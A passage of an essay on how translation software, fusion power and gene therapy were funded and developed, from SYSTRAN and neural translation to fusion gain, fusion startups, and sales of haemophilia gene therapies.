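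ARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, helped fund Candide and had it tested against SYSTRAN on French texts. In 1993 Candide scored 0.580 for fluency, on a scale from 0 to 1, and SYSTRAN scored 0.540. SYSTRAN scored higher for preserving meaning, 0.743 to 0.670. A research program in its fifth year was roughly level with a commercial product that had been on sale for more than twenty. By then Candide combined statistical methods with a little knowledge from the older rule-based approach. It translated names and numbers by rule and rearranged phrases such as "my aunt's pen" into something closer to French order.

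IBM had no product from this work. Language Industry Monitor's *IBM* (1992) found no clear sign that the company planned one soon, and reported that Robert Mercer, one of the group's leaders, did not know whether machine translation would succeed. He was much surer that the rival method would fail, predicting at the same conference that "rationalist methods", meaning rules, would be on the scrapheap in five years (Language Industry Monitor, 1992). In about 1993, he and Peter Brown left for a hedge fund.

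### Google changes method twice

Rules lasted longer than Mercer expected, but by 2005 the statistical programs were well ahead on at least some languages. The US standards institute NIST had run yearly tests since 2001, at first as part of a defence research programme, according to LDC's *NIST 2005 Open Machine Translation (OpenMT) Evaluation*. NIST scored entries with IBM's BLEU measure, which counts how many short runs of words a translation shares with human translations of the same text and gives a perfect match a score of 1.

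In NIST's (2005) results for Arabic news, Google's statistical program had a BLEU score of 0.513, IBM's 0.465 and SYSTRAN 0.108. The gap was smaller for Chinese, where Google scored 0.353 and SYSTRAN 0.147. NIST warned that these were research systems and that the results were not a test of products. BLEU also gives little credit for a correct translation whose wording differs from the human reference translations, which probably hurt SYSTRAN more than programs that had learned from human translations. Still, the measure alone is unlikely to explain why Google's Arabic score was almost five times SYSTRAN's.

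Och (2005) explained on Google's blog, in *The machines do the translating*, that the company's models learned from documents and their translations. Google opened a statistical service for Arabic in 2006 and dropped SYSTRAN from its remaining languages in 2007. Outside Google, rule-based and statistical systems still competed. SYSTRAN took part in the 2006 contest at WMT, a yearly meeting on machine translation (Koehn 2025, *20 Years of WMT*). Koehn (2009) was still comparing the two methods in *20 Years of Statistical Machine Translation*, and pointed out that the contest used news, for which researchers had no parallel texts to learn from.

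The next method was the neural network. It converts each French word into a list of numbers, then adjusts each list through layers of arithmetic according to the other words in the sentence, so *devoirs* gets different numbers in a sentence about school than in one about citizenship. The network then writes the English one word at a time, using the French sentence and the English so far to give every word in its vocabulary a probability. In training, the computer slightly changes the network's internal numbers to make each word in a human translation more likely. After millions of sentences, the network should give "homework" a much higher probability than "duties" once it has written "The dog ate my".

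In 2014 Sutskever, Vinyals and Le at Google reported that their new neural network achieved a BLEU score of 34.8 for English to French (researchers had begun to multiply the scores by 100), against 33.3 for a statistical system. In the same year Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio added a mechanism called attention, which recalculates how much weight to give each word of the original for each word the network writes. Google began moving its public service to neural translation in September 2016. Its researchers reported 60 percent fewer errors on average than with the statistical system, though their judges saw only simple, isolated sentences.

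Those networks read a sentence one word after another, which made training slow. *Attention Is All You Need*, by Vaswani and colleagues (2017), introduced the transformer, which relates all the words in a sentence to one another at once. Graphics chips can do many such calculations at the same time. The paper's main test was translation. The transformer scored 28.4 from English into German, over two points better than any earlier system, and 41.8 from English into French after three and a half days of training on eight chips. Today's large language models are based on this design.

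### General models against translation systems

A general language model is a very large network, usually a transformer, that has learned to predict the next word in all kinds of text. Its training text includes many languages and many translations. A user types the French sentence and asks for it in English, and the model produces a likely reply, one word at a time. The user can also tell the model that the sentence comes from a school newsletter, information that earlier methods could make little use of.

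By 2024 these models were doing well enough for Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, to announce the "LLM era" in their subtitle, while adding that translation was not solved. The following year's contest covered 60 systems, and professional translators and other bilingual judges scored the best of them in 16 language pairs. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report that Google's general model Gemini 2.5 Pro led or shared the lead among machines in 14 pairs. In ten it equalled or beat the human translation. A selection of the scores, out of 100, shows how much depends on the language:

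| From English into | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Best model tuned for translation | Online service "B" | Human translator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 83.8 | 88.4 | Not judged | 82.1 |
| Ukrainian | 90.3 | 90.0 | Not judged | 87.3 |
| Japanese | 85.8 | 85.7 | 78.0 | 89.2 |
| Serbian | 94.2 | 92.2 | 90.6 | 88.7 |
| Estonian | 78.8 | 72.6 | 60.2 | 83.1 |
| Icelandic | 77.6 | 63.2 | 51.8 | 87.5 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 60.6 | 34.6 | 1.7 | 78.5 |

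The human translators were professionals but still made errors, so a program could beat them without being perfect. For Egyptian Arabic, many programs wrote standard Arabic instead of the dialect, and the judges marked them down heavily. GPT-4.1, another general model, scored 77.0. No translation into Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, scored above 10, including the human one.

Dranch (2025), in *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark*, concludes that commercial translation services scored below large language models on every task. This is true of the best language models, but online service "B", one of three commercial services that the organisers kept anonymous, beat the general model Claude 4 at translating into Serbian, Estonian and Icelandic.

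Dedicated and general systems also overlap. Nearly every team in 2025 started from a language model, and most of the dedicated systems were small general models with extra training in translation. Algharb, the winner for Chinese, has 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and builds on the Chinese general model Qwen 3. Small models are cheaper to run. Translating the main test set cost the organisers about $250 with Gemini and $32 with GPT-4.1.

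Automatic scores can also make specialist models look better than they are. Shy-hunyuan-MT, another small model, came first in the automatic ranking for all but one of the language pairs, but human judges usually placed it lower, perhaps because its developers had used automatic scores to train it. WMT (2026) therefore planned to have people judge every system in the 2026 contest except the obviously bad ones.

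The 2026 entries rely even more on general models. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, entered all 23 translation directions with language models that write a series of candidate translations and then vote on them in pairs. The Tencent Hunyuan Team (2026), in *Hy-MT3*, compared its own translation model with rivals on most of the 2026 test, using AI models as judges. Tencent's model scored 85.6 and Microsoft's translation service 66.5, while the general models GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, which reason before they answer, scored 89.5 and 89.2. DeepSeek's model scored highest, at 92.6, but it was also one of the two judges. A separate AI judge scored Tencent's model and GPT-6.1 Sol almost equally, at 81.1 and 81.7.

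AI judges deserve some trust here. *Hy-MT3* also reports that in the 2026 contest for evaluation methods, the best of them matched human judgments more closely than the older word-matching measures did. General models therefore still lead on quality, though the margin depends on the judge. The specialist is close behind and uses only about 3 billion parameters at a time.

### What the early revenue bought

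SYSTRAN's customers paid for dictionaries and rules in one language pair after another, and for the staff who maintained them. Statistical and neural programs needed hardly any of this. But the sales showed that people would accept rough translations if they came quickly, which ALPAC had doubted, and Google already had users for its own system by the time it had one. That market knowledge was probably the most useful thing to come from the rule-based programs.

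Patrons paid for the methods that replaced hand-written rules. IBM funded Brown and Mercer's group with income from its other business and help from ARPA, and Google funded its translation research with advertising revenue. General language models have investors and large revenues of their own, mostly from customers who want something other than translation. Google's translation research also helped its competitors, because Google published the transformer and anyone could build on it.

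The most valuable contribution came from people who were not trying to build a translation program. Canada employed translators because its parliament worked in two languages, and their translations became IBM's training data. The proceedings of the European Parliament were used the same way in the first WMT contest, in 2005. Car makers had similarly helped the Wrights by improving engines for customers who wanted to drive.

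More money would probably not have made hand-written rules work. The Canadian project lasted sixteen years and never produced a usable translation of a debate, and SYSTRAN had a long head start over Candide. It is harder to say whether the statistical method could have come sooner. Booth's group was working on something like it around 1970, but with little computer-readable text and far slower machines than IBM had in 1990. Steadier funding might have produced the method some years earlier, but hardly as early as 1972.

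Which technology arrived first again depends on the capability. Rule-based programs were the first to translate weather bulletins well enough for daily use and the first to give readers the gist of a foreign document, and those were the versions their developers could sell. They never translated ordinary text as well as a professional, but general models did so in 2025 for ten of the sixteen language pairs at the WMT translation contest. SYSTRAN's entry that year was a version of EuroLLM, a language model developed with European Union funding, and its best result was a finish between thirteenth and sixteenth.

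## Fusion power

The goal of fusion power is a plant that supplies more electricity than it uses. Governments have paid for research since the 1950s, but nobody has built such a plant yet. SYSTRAN could sell poor translations because they were still useful. A fusion reactor that almost works is not useful in the same way, because it consumes more electricity than it produces. In recent years several companies have started to sell other things along the way, such as medical isotopes and magnets, while their rivals sell nothing and rely on investors' money.

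### What a fusion plant must do

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. The easiest fuel to fuse is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Their nuclei join to form helium and give off a neutron, which carries away four fifths of the energy. Nuclei repel each other, so they fuse in useful numbers only at 100 million degrees or more. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from their nuclei, and contact with a solid wall would cool it at once. A tokamak, the most studied type of reactor, uses magnetic fields to hold the plasma in a ring-shaped chamber. Laser fusion uses beams of light to crush a tiny capsule of fuel, which fuses before it can fly apart.

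In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out how good the conditions have to be. Physicists now usually summarise them with the triple product,

n × T × τ,

where n is the number of nuclei per cubic metre, T the temperature, and τ the confinement time, roughly how long the plasma would take to lose its heat if nobody replaced it. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, measure T in kiloelectronvolts (1 keV is about 11.6 million degrees). For an idealised plasma they calculate that fusion power equals the heating power at a triple product of 4.6 × 10²⁰, and that the plasma keeps itself hot without any heating, a state called ignition, at 2.9 × 10²¹. Both figures assume 14 keV, or about 160 million degrees. At a typical tokamak density of 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, the plasma would have to hold its heat for a third of a second in the first case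 and two seconds in the second. A denser plasma can make up for a shorter confinement time. A cold one cannot be rescued in this way, because below about 50 million degrees it radiates heat faster than fusion replaces it.

The energy gain is the fusion energy released divided by the energy that the heating system or laser delivers. A gain of 1 is scientific break-even, but a power station needs a higher gain because its equipment wastes energy. In Wurzel and Hsu's typical figures for magnetic machines, 70 percent of the electricity used for heating reaches the plasma, and a steam turbine converts 40 percent of the total heat output into electricity. A plant that uses 100 megawatts (MW) of electricity for heating then generates 28 × (gain + 1) MW.

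| Energy gain | Electricity made (MW) | Left to sell after using 100 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 | Nothing (72 short) |
| 0.64 | 46 | Nothing (54 short) |
| 1 | 56 | Nothing (44 short) |
| 2.6 | 100 | Nothing |
| 10 | 308 | 208 |
| 20 | 588 | 488 |

Developers therefore earn nothing from electricity until they pass a gain of 2.6, and a plant just above that would earn far too little to cover its cost. Wurzel and Hsu think a practical magnetic plant needs a gain of about 20. A laser plant needs about 100, because even a good laser would turn only about a tenth of its electricity into light. They use the name "Kitty Hawk moment" only for when a machine releases more fusion energy than it draws in electricity from the grid.

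### The experimental record

Tokamaks improved very quickly for a quarter of a century. According to *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025), the Soviet T-3 reached a triple product of 2 × 10¹⁶ in 1969, and TFTR, at Princeton, reached 7.9 × 10²⁰ in 1995. That is a 40,000-fold rise, or a doubling about every 20 months. Thirty years later, no tokamak had beaten TFTR's figure. Yet TFTR's gain was only 0.27, partly because its plasma was much hotter than the ideal and partly because the triple product describes the centre of the plasma, where conditions are best.

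The European tokamak JET, in England, reached a gain of 0.64 in 1997. It later set records for the total energy from one experiment, with 59 megajoules in 2021 and 69 in 2023, about the heat from burning two litres of petrol. Those experiments had lower gains, 0.33 and 0.37, because JET's operators were practising long pulses for its successor rather than trying for a high gain.

The first machine to pass break-even was a laser, the National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California. The US nuclear weapons programme built it mainly to study weapons without exploding them. NIF achieved a gain of 1.5 on 5 December 2022 and 4.13 in April 2025. These figures count only the laser light that enters the target as the energy input. The laser needs about 300 megajoules of electricity to produce 2 megajoules of light, so the best shot returned only about 3 percent of that electricity as heat.

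JET's successor is ITER, a much larger tokamak that 35 nations are building in southern France. It should produce 500 MW of fusion power from 50 MW of heating, a gain of 10, but it will not generate electricity. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reports that construction began in 2010 with a first plasma planned for 2018, that in 2016 the date moved to 2025, and that in 2024 the organisation announced a new plan in which the first serious operation, with deuterium alone, begins in 2035. Wurzel and Hsu list 2039 for the most important results, with deuterium and tritium. Assembly has recently gone better. According to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026), workers lowered the seventh of the reactor's nine main sections into place in November 2026, and the last should follow by mid-2027.

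### The plan of 1976

Many fusion researchers say fusion power stations are late because governments never paid for them. Their best evidence is *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), in which ERDA, the US government's energy research agency, set out five levels of effort, called Logics, and estimated when each would lead to a demonstration power plant.

| Level of effort | Demonstration plant | Cost from 1978 (billions of 1978 dollars) |
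|---|---|---|
| I: steady research | Perhaps never | No estimate |
| II: moderate growth | About 2005 | 16.2 |
| III: aggressive | 1998 | 15.5 |
| IV: accelerated | About 1993 | 14.8 |
| V: maximum | About 1990 | 20.1 |

Up to a point, the faster programmes were also cheaper overall, because they paid for fewer years of salaries and running costs. But they needed much more money early on. Under Logic III, the yearly budget would have risen from $410 million in 1978 to $879 million in 1988.

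In 1980 Congress passed a law setting a goal of a demonstration fusion plant by 2000. President Carter signed the act in October, just as the energy crisis was ending, and Nuclear News (2002) reports that the government never carried out the act's provisions. GAO's *Status of DOE's Implementation of the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act* (1983) warned that funding was below what the act envisioned. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Magnetic Fusion Program Plan* (1985) attributed the change in priorities to changed energy and economic circumstances. By 1990 the country had spent about $11 billion on fusion in 1990 dollars, while the 1976 plan implied a total of $36 billion. For 1996, Congress appropriated 40 percent less than the department had requested and told it to concentrate on the underlying science, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Fusion Energy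 Sciences Program*.

### Too little money, or too hard?

The planners had warned that research at the lowest funding level might never produce a fusion power plant, and the United States still has none. Their plan called for at least three more large tokamaks after TFTR, including an engineering test reactor and a plant to make the first net electricity. *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* says that the country built no major new tokamak after TFTR. The triple product also stopped rising rapidly in the 1990s, when bigger machines stopped being built. One would expect this slowdown if progress was limited by money.

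The planners thought the date would also depend on the experiments. With Logic III funding, they expected a tokamak plant in 1995 if the experiments went well and in 2005 if they went badly. Going from Logic II to Logic V funding moved the date by fifteen years. If the physics results were poor, they would reassess the whole approach, and they gave no date for that.

They were also setting a timetable that depended on physics they didn't yet know. In 1982, experimenters discovered that a plasma suddenly holds its heat much better once the heating power passes a certain threshold. ITER's design depends on this effect. *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma* (Lee, 2026) describes a Swiss model that can finally predict the threshold reliably. The surprise was welcome, but a plan that sets a date for the final reactor before anyone knows about such an effect is partly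 guesswork.

The machines that got funding were also late or disappointing. TFTR's builders hoped to reach break-even but did not. NIF's scientists expected to reach it by 2012 but took ten years longer. ITER's first operation has slipped by 17 years even though its members have kept paying. Feore (2026), in *Brussels bets on fusion power*, reports that the estimate for Europe's share alone has risen to €25.8 billion. Some of ITER's trouble comes from its organisation rather than from physics, but a larger budget would not have removed that problem. Europe and South Korea, for example, divide the nine sections of the reactor vessel between them.

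A fusion power plant needs more than a high gain. Of the 21 areas of work that ERDA's planners listed, four were physics and 17 were engineering, including materials, maintenance, and tritium handling. Tritium is scarce in nature, so a plant has to make its own by surrounding the plasma with lithium. The plant's walls also have to survive years of neutron bombardment. No experiment has yet tested all this together at the scale of a power station.

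Lack of money is probably enough to explain why the United States has no demonstration fusion plant, because the country never built the machines that were supposed to lead to one. Judging by the projects that were funded, full funding seems more likely to have delivered the plant ten or twenty years late than in 1998 as planned. Even with that delay, the United States would already have a plant. The government's interest depended on the price of oil, and fusion had no customers to fund it when oil became cheap.

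### Why fission was so much faster

Fission, which splits heavy nuclei instead of joining light ones, had no customers at first either. Physicists in Chicago produced the first controlled chain reaction in December 1942. Less than twelve years later, in June 1954, the Soviet Union connected a small reactor at Obninsk to the grid. Britain's Calder Hall followed in 1956 and the American station at Shippingport in 1957.

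Governments paid for nearly all of the early development of fission, and electricity was seldom their main reason. The United States spent about $2 billion on its wartime bomb project, which included large reactors for making plutonium. Calder Hall also made plutonium for weapons, and Shippingport grew out of the US Navy's work on reactors for ships. So a technology can develop quickly without early revenue if a wealthy funder wants it urgently.

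Fission was also easier. The Chicago reactor was a pile of graphite and uranium at room temperature, and it ran at half a watt. A pile that is too small cannot sustain a chain reaction, but the physicists built one that was large enough in their first year of serious funding. They could then build larger reactors on a principle they knew worked, whereas fusion researchers have to build an enormous machine before they can find out whether it works.

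Comparing fusion power with the hydrogen bomb gives a rough check on how much the funders' eagerness mattered. The United States badly wanted a hydrogen bomb and tested its first large fusion explosion in 1952. That device used a fission bomb to create the heat and pressure, which doesn't help in building a power station. The governments that wanted the bomb also funded controlled fusion from the 1950s on, though less generously, and seventy years later they have no fusion power station. The smaller funding explains some of that gap, but the greater difficulty of controlled fusion must explain a lot of it.

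### Selling something other than electricity

A fusion device that runs at a net energy loss still produces neutrons, which some people will pay for. SHINE Technologies, in Wisconsin, has built its strategy on this. It started with neutron testing, which shows flaws inside industrial parts, and moved on to medical isotopes. It plans to recycle spent nuclear fuel next and to produce fusion energy last. To make isotopes, it fires a beam of deuterium into tritium gas, and the resulting neutrons split uranium into products that hospitals use for scans. Customers pay for the isotopes, so it doesn't matter that the process consumes far more energy than it releases.

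SHINE is still in the early part of this plan. In October 2026 the US government finalised a $263 million loan to help complete its large isotope plant, according to The Madison Focal's *Janesville isotope plant gets $263 million in finalized federal financing* (2026). For the recycling stage, SHINE has agreed with the French company newcleo to explore supplying material from spent fuel, according to WisBusiness' *SHINE enters agreement for advancing efforts to recycle spent nuclear fuel* (2026).

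The weak point of SHINE's strategy is how much of its current work would transfer to a power station. In a device like SHINE's, most of the beam's particles slow down long before they can fuse. Wurzel and Hsu point out that this makes break-even inherently difficult, though perhaps not impossible, to reach. SHINE's staff are learning to handle tritium, work with regulators and run a neutron source every day. That experience would be useful in a power station, but SHINE would probably need a different kind of machine to produce the power.

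Other companies sell neutrons and radiation in different ways. The British company Astral Systems raised £23 million in June 2026 to make more medical isotopes, and Dina (2026), in *Astral Systems £23M raise targets cancer isotopes*, calls it a rare fusion firm that already earns revenue. Fuse (2026), a Californian company, offers radiation testing on its way to fusion energy and has a five-year research agreement with the Nevada National Security Sites, part of the US nuclear weapons complex. Its early work may transfer better to fusion power, because radiation testing and a future power station both benefit from more fusion in each pulse. In August, Fuse announced that it had produced 1.27 × 10¹² neutrons in one shot, a record for a fusion company, as Proctor (2026) reports in *Fuse Touts 'Highest' Neutron Yield by Any Fusion Company*. Even if every neutron came from fusing deuterium and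 tritium, the shot released less than 4 joules of fusion energy, compared with over 8 million joules in NIF's best shot.

TAE Technologies, also in California, instead turned its fusion research into a medical product. Its heating system fires beams of particles into the plasma, and in 2018 it set up a separate company, TAE Life Sciences, to treat cancer with similar accelerators. The patient takes a drug containing boron, which collects in the tumour, and a neutron beam then splits the boron atoms, killing the cells around them. This may become a good business, but the knowledge has mostly flowed from fusion to medicine. The highest triple product Wurzel and Hsu list for TAE's own reactor experiments is 2.3 × 10¹⁷, from 2021, which is about 2,000 times below break-even for deuterium and tritium. TAE hopes to use hydrogen and boron, a fuel that is much harder to burn.

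Of the products a fusion company can sell along the way, superconducting magnets seem most likely to help it build a reactor. The plasma pressure that a magnetic field can hold rises with the square of the field's strength, and fusion power rises with the square of the pressure. Doubling the field can therefore raise the power from a given volume 16-fold. A company that learns to make stronger magnets for customers is doing much of the work that its own reactor needs. Tokamak Energy, in Britain, has a division that sells magnets. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), in Massachusetts, has supplied them to other fusion projects, but it first developed them for its own reactor with investors' money.

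### The direct route, and who is ahead

CFS is mainly trying to go straight to power. It is building a tokamak called SPARC, which it expects to pass break-even, and then plans to build a power station called ARC. *CFS Publishes Papers Validating Physics of ARC Fusion Power Plant* (Proctor, 2026) reports that the company published five peer-reviewed papers on ARC's physics in June 2026. In *Nuclear-fusion firm says plant will deliver electricity to grid* (Gibney, 2026), the company says the papers "confirm" that ARC will make more electricity than it uses, but other researchers say that only results from a working reactor can show this and that large engineering problems remain. *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026) makes the company's case for SPARC but concedes that only one machine, NIF, has passed break-even so far.

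Helion Energy, in Washington state, has promised Microsoft electricity by 2028, according to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026). Investors value Helion at $15.5 billion, but Neuhauser's *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (2026) reports that by September the company was hedging on its timeline. Tennessee granted Type One Energy a commercial fusion licence the same month, according to Nuclear Newswire's *Tennessee issues commercial fusion license to Type One Energy* (2026), but the licence is a legal approval and does not advance the physics.

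Most of these companies are private and do not publish their sales, so outsiders cannot properly compare their revenue. Their funding is easier to compare. CFS raised another $1 billion in a single round in July 2026 (Proctor, 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*). That is almost four times SHINE's federal loan and roughly thirty times what Astral raised. The industry raised a record $4.48 billion in twelve months and has raised $14.24 billion since 2021 (Power Technology, 2026, *Nuclear fusion industry attracts record annual funding of $4.48bn*).

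The companies with early products are ahead in finding customers but show no sign of being closer to fusion power. SHINE has put energy last among its goals, and Fuse and TAE are far from break-even. CFS probably has the strongest case because it uses the type of magnetic machine with the best experimental record. Much of that record came from government work. CFS's investors are patrons in the sense used here, and they currently provide far more money than the market for isotopes or radiation tests could.

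That could change if SPARC fails or Helion misses its date by many years. Investors might then lose interest, as Congress did in the 1980s, and a firm with hospitals or weapons laboratories among its customers would have a better chance of surviving until the next good idea. Governments would still matter in either case. SHINE depends on a federal loan, and the NNSA, which runs the American weapons laboratories, has signed an agreement to collaborate with Pacific Fusion, which has no product to sell (NNSA, 2026). Even Helion's chief executive wants more help from Congress, through a tax credit for clean manufacturing, according to Heatmap's *What the CEO of America’s Second-Richest Fusion Company Wants* (2026).

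## Gene therapy

Gene therapy treats disease by changing the genes in a patient's cells. For decades the field, like fusion, produced almost nothing that could be sold, and governments, charities and investors paid for the research. Gene therapy has since reached its goal, which fusion has not, and doctors can now treat several inherited diseases with a single dose. But some of these treatments found hardly any buyers, because patients already had drugs that worked and kept getting better.

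### How to add or edit a gene

Many inherited diseases result from one faulty gene, which leaves the body short of a protein. The most direct remedy is to add a working copy. Viruses are good at getting genetic material into cells, so researchers replace most of a virus's own genes with the human gene. They can give this virus to the patient or, as *Progresses towards safe and efficient gene therapy vectors* describes, add the gene to the patient's cells in a laboratory and return the cells.

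A retrovirus inserts the new gene into the cell's chromosomes, so the cell copies it whenever it divides. This suits blood stem cells, which divide throughout life, but the gene may land next to one that can cause cancer. An adeno-associated virus (AAV) mostly leaves the gene outside the chromosomes. That lowers the cancer risk, but the gene gradually disappears as cells divide and die. It should last well in nerve cells, which don't divide, and less well in the liver. Patients also develop antibodies to AAV, so they cannot have a second dose.

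Gene editing alters the patient's own DNA instead of adding a separate gene. In CRISPR, a short strand of RNA guides an enzyme to a chosen place in the DNA, where the enzyme cuts it. Casgevy, which British and American regulators approved in 2023 for sickle cell disease, uses such a cut to disable a genetic switch in blood stem cells. The switch normally stops the body making fetal haemoglobin after birth. Without it, the patient makes fetal haemoglobin again, which carries oxygen in place of much of the faulty adult form.

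### From the first trial to the first sales

In 1990 the US Food and Drug Administration allowed a trial on two children with ADA-SCID, a severe immune deficiency. It was the first gene therapy trial the agency had approved as an attempt at treatment, according to *Regulatory and Scientific Advancements in Gene Therapy*. Doctors used a retrovirus to add the missing gene to the children's blood cells. The first patient, a four-year-old girl, began to make the protein but still had to take her usual medicine.

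By the mid-1990s the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) were spending about $200 million a year on gene therapy, according to Time's *Has Gene Therapy Stalled?*. Kreeger counted more than 100 trials, with nearly 600 patients, about five years after the first (*Pioneer James Wilson Reflects On Gene Therapy's Hopes, Hype*). The NIH director asked a panel to review the spending. Its report, Orkin and Motulsky's *Report and Recommendations of the Panel to Assess the NIH Investment* (1995), called the field a logical extension of basic research. BioCentury's *Gene therapy wins faint praise* (1995) reported that the panel also thought the field's promoters had raised false hopes and that NIH should move money to basic research. The panel also criticised companies for using trials to attract investors, according to Brown's *Industry Researchers Decry Tone Of NIH Gene Therapy Panel Report*. Trials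 were the nearest thing these companies had to an early product. They helped to sell shares, which probably encouraged companies to treat patients before anyone had a reliable virus.

In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a mild form of a metabolic disease, joined a trial that used an adenovirus to carry a gene to the liver. His immune system reacted violently, and he died of organ failure four days later. Two monkeys had earlier developed similar liver damage, according to *CRISPR Gene Therapy*. Then five of 20 children in trials for the immune deficiency SCID-X1 developed leukaemia. *Gene therapy of rare diseases as a milestone in medicine* explains that the retrovirus carrying the new gene had inserted it near LMO2, a gene that can make blood cells multiply out of control. A sixth child fell ill fifteen years later. These cases "basically brought the development" of gene therapies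 to a halt, according to *Biological Barriers for Drug Delivery and Development of Innovative Therapeutic Approaches*.

Some patrons kept funding gene therapy. Fondazione Telethon, a charity founded in 1990 by an Italian patients' organisation for muscular dystrophy, set up a gene therapy institute with a Milan hospital in 1995. The drug company GSK joined as a partner only in 2010, according to *Fondazione Telethon and Unione Italiana Lotta alla Distrofia Muscolare, a successful partnership*. Their work led to Strimvelis, a treatment for ADA-SCID that won European approval in 2016. Monaco and Faccio (2017) point out in *Patient‐driven search for rare disease therapies* that charities rarely take part directly in key steps of developing such a treatment.

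Strimvelis worked well but earned very little. All 18 children who received it during development were alive at least three years later. Italy agreed to pay €594,000 per patient, less than the cost of long-term enzyme replacement, according to *Early Insights from Commercialization of Gene Therapies in Europe*. But a conference abstract in *9th European Conference on Rare Diseases & Orphan Products* (2018) reports only five children treated after approval. At the Italian price, revenue from those five would be about €3 million, after twenty years of research. Telethon later took over the supply when the treatment's commercial owner gave it up.

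In 2012 Glybera, a treatment for a rare disorder of fat metabolism, became the first gene therapy approved in Europe. Its maker, uniQure, let the approval lapse in 2017 after a single commercial sale. Luxturna, an American treatment for an inherited form of blindness, won approval that same year and cost $850,000 for both eyes. By then investors were interested again. In 2018 the drug company Novartis paid $8.7 billion for AveXis, a firm with no sales, mainly to obtain Zolgensma, a treatment for the muscle-wasting disease spinal muscular atrophy. The FDA approved Zolgensma the next year based on one small trial with short follow-up, according to *Development and Use of Gene Therapy Orphan Drugs*. The treatment cost $2.1 million and sold well.

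### Two routes for haemophilia

Haemophilia is a good disease for comparing the two strategies because both had the same patients and insurers. People with haemophilia A lack a clotting protein called factor VIII, and people with the rarer haemophilia B lack factor IX. Both groups bleed easily, often into their joints.

One line of hemophilia treatments produced something to sell at every stage. From the 1960s, manufacturers concentrated the missing clotting factor from donated blood plasma. Scientists cloned the genes for factors VIII and IX in the early 1980s, which let companies grow the proteins in animal cells without using donors' blood. The first of these products went on sale in 1992, and longer-lasting versions followed from 2014. Hemlibra (emicizumab), which the FDA approved in 2017, is an antibody that takes the place of factor VIII by holding two other clotting proteins together.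 Patients inject it under the skin every one to four weeks, whereas they often inject the older products into a vein several times a week.

The last step, the antibody Hemlibra, came from newcomers to hemophilia. Chugai, Roche's Japanese subsidiary, developed it, and both companies had made their money from other drugs. Sales of clotting factor showed that insurers would spend a great deal on preventing bleeds, but those sales did not pay for Hemlibra's development.

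The other route aimed to put the same copied genes into the patient's liver. Haemophilia seemed an ideal test because it involves one gene and even a modest rise in the missing protein helps. The first approvals still took about forty years. European regulators approved Roctavian for haemophilia A in August 2022, and American regulators did so in 2023. For haemophilia B, American regulators approved Hemgenix in November 2022 and Pfizer's Beqvez in 2024.

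The two routes had fairly similar medical results. In a large trial, patients who switched from regular factor VIII to Hemlibra had 68 percent fewer bleeds, according to Roche (2018). Over five years, Hemgenix cut bleeds by 63 percent, from 4.16 a year to 1.52, and 94 percent of patients could stop regular treatment, according to CSL (2026), the Australian company that sells it. *How Close Are We to Achieving Durable and Efficacious Gene Therapy* reports that Beqvez cut bleeds by 71 percent, from 4.43 a year to 1.3. These trials covered different diseases and counted bleeds in different ways, so small differences between their results mean little.

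The commercial results were nothing alike:

| | Hemlibra | Roctavian | Hemgenix | Beqvez |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | Haemophilia A | Haemophilia A | Haemophilia B | Haemophilia B |
| Treatment | Regular injections | One dose | One dose | One dose |
| US list price | Paid per injection | $2.9 million | $3.5 million | $3.5 million |
| Latest yearly sales | CHF 4,754 million | $36 million | About $115 million | None disclosed |
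| Commercial patients | About 10,000 (estimate) | About 23 (estimate) | Over 100 | None |
| Late 2026 | On sale | Withdrawn | On sale, limited supply | Dropped |

Roche (2026) gives the figure for Hemlibra, whose sales were still growing by 11 percent a year. Fierce Pharma's *BioMarin pulls hemophilia gene therapy Roctavian, taking $240M hit* gives Roctavian's 2025 sales. The estimate of 23 patients is Roctavian's total sales, about $65 million, divided by its list price, so discounts would make the true number somewhat higher. Hemgenix's sales are the previous year's $92 million plus the 25 percent growth reported in BiotechDispatch's *CSL absorbs loss in reset year as investors back its plasma-led recovery*. Its patient count comes from Long (2026), *Our Continued Commitment to the Hemophilia B Community*.

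Analysts had predicted that Roctavian's sales would peak at $2.2 billion a year, according to BioPharma Dive. Its maker, BioMarin, first forecast sales of $100–200 million for 2023 but sold $3.5 million, according to MedPath's *BioMarin to Divest Roctavian Gene Therapy Following Commercial Struggles*.

### Why so few people bought them

Price alone does not explain it, because the rival treatments are also extremely expensive. A Dutch model by Ten Ham and colleagues, which *Cost-effectiveness of emicizumab for the treatment of hemophilia A* summarises, compared Roctavian with Hemlibra over ten years. Roctavian patients cost €2.8 million each and Hemlibra patients €4.3 million. The Roctavian patients also did slightly better, gaining the equivalent of seven more weeks in full health. (The cost of Hemlibra in this model, over €400,000 a year, is also the basis for the estimate of 10,000 patients.)

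The saving comes late, though. An insurer pays for Roctavian upfront and breaks even after 5.7 years if the patient would otherwise have used Hemlibra, or 8 years if he would have used factor VIII, according to *Engineered Factor VIII*. The insurer loses money if the effect fades before then, and an American insurer may also lose the patient to a competitor by that time. Long trials already discourage investment in many drugs, and here the main selling point takes a decade to prove.

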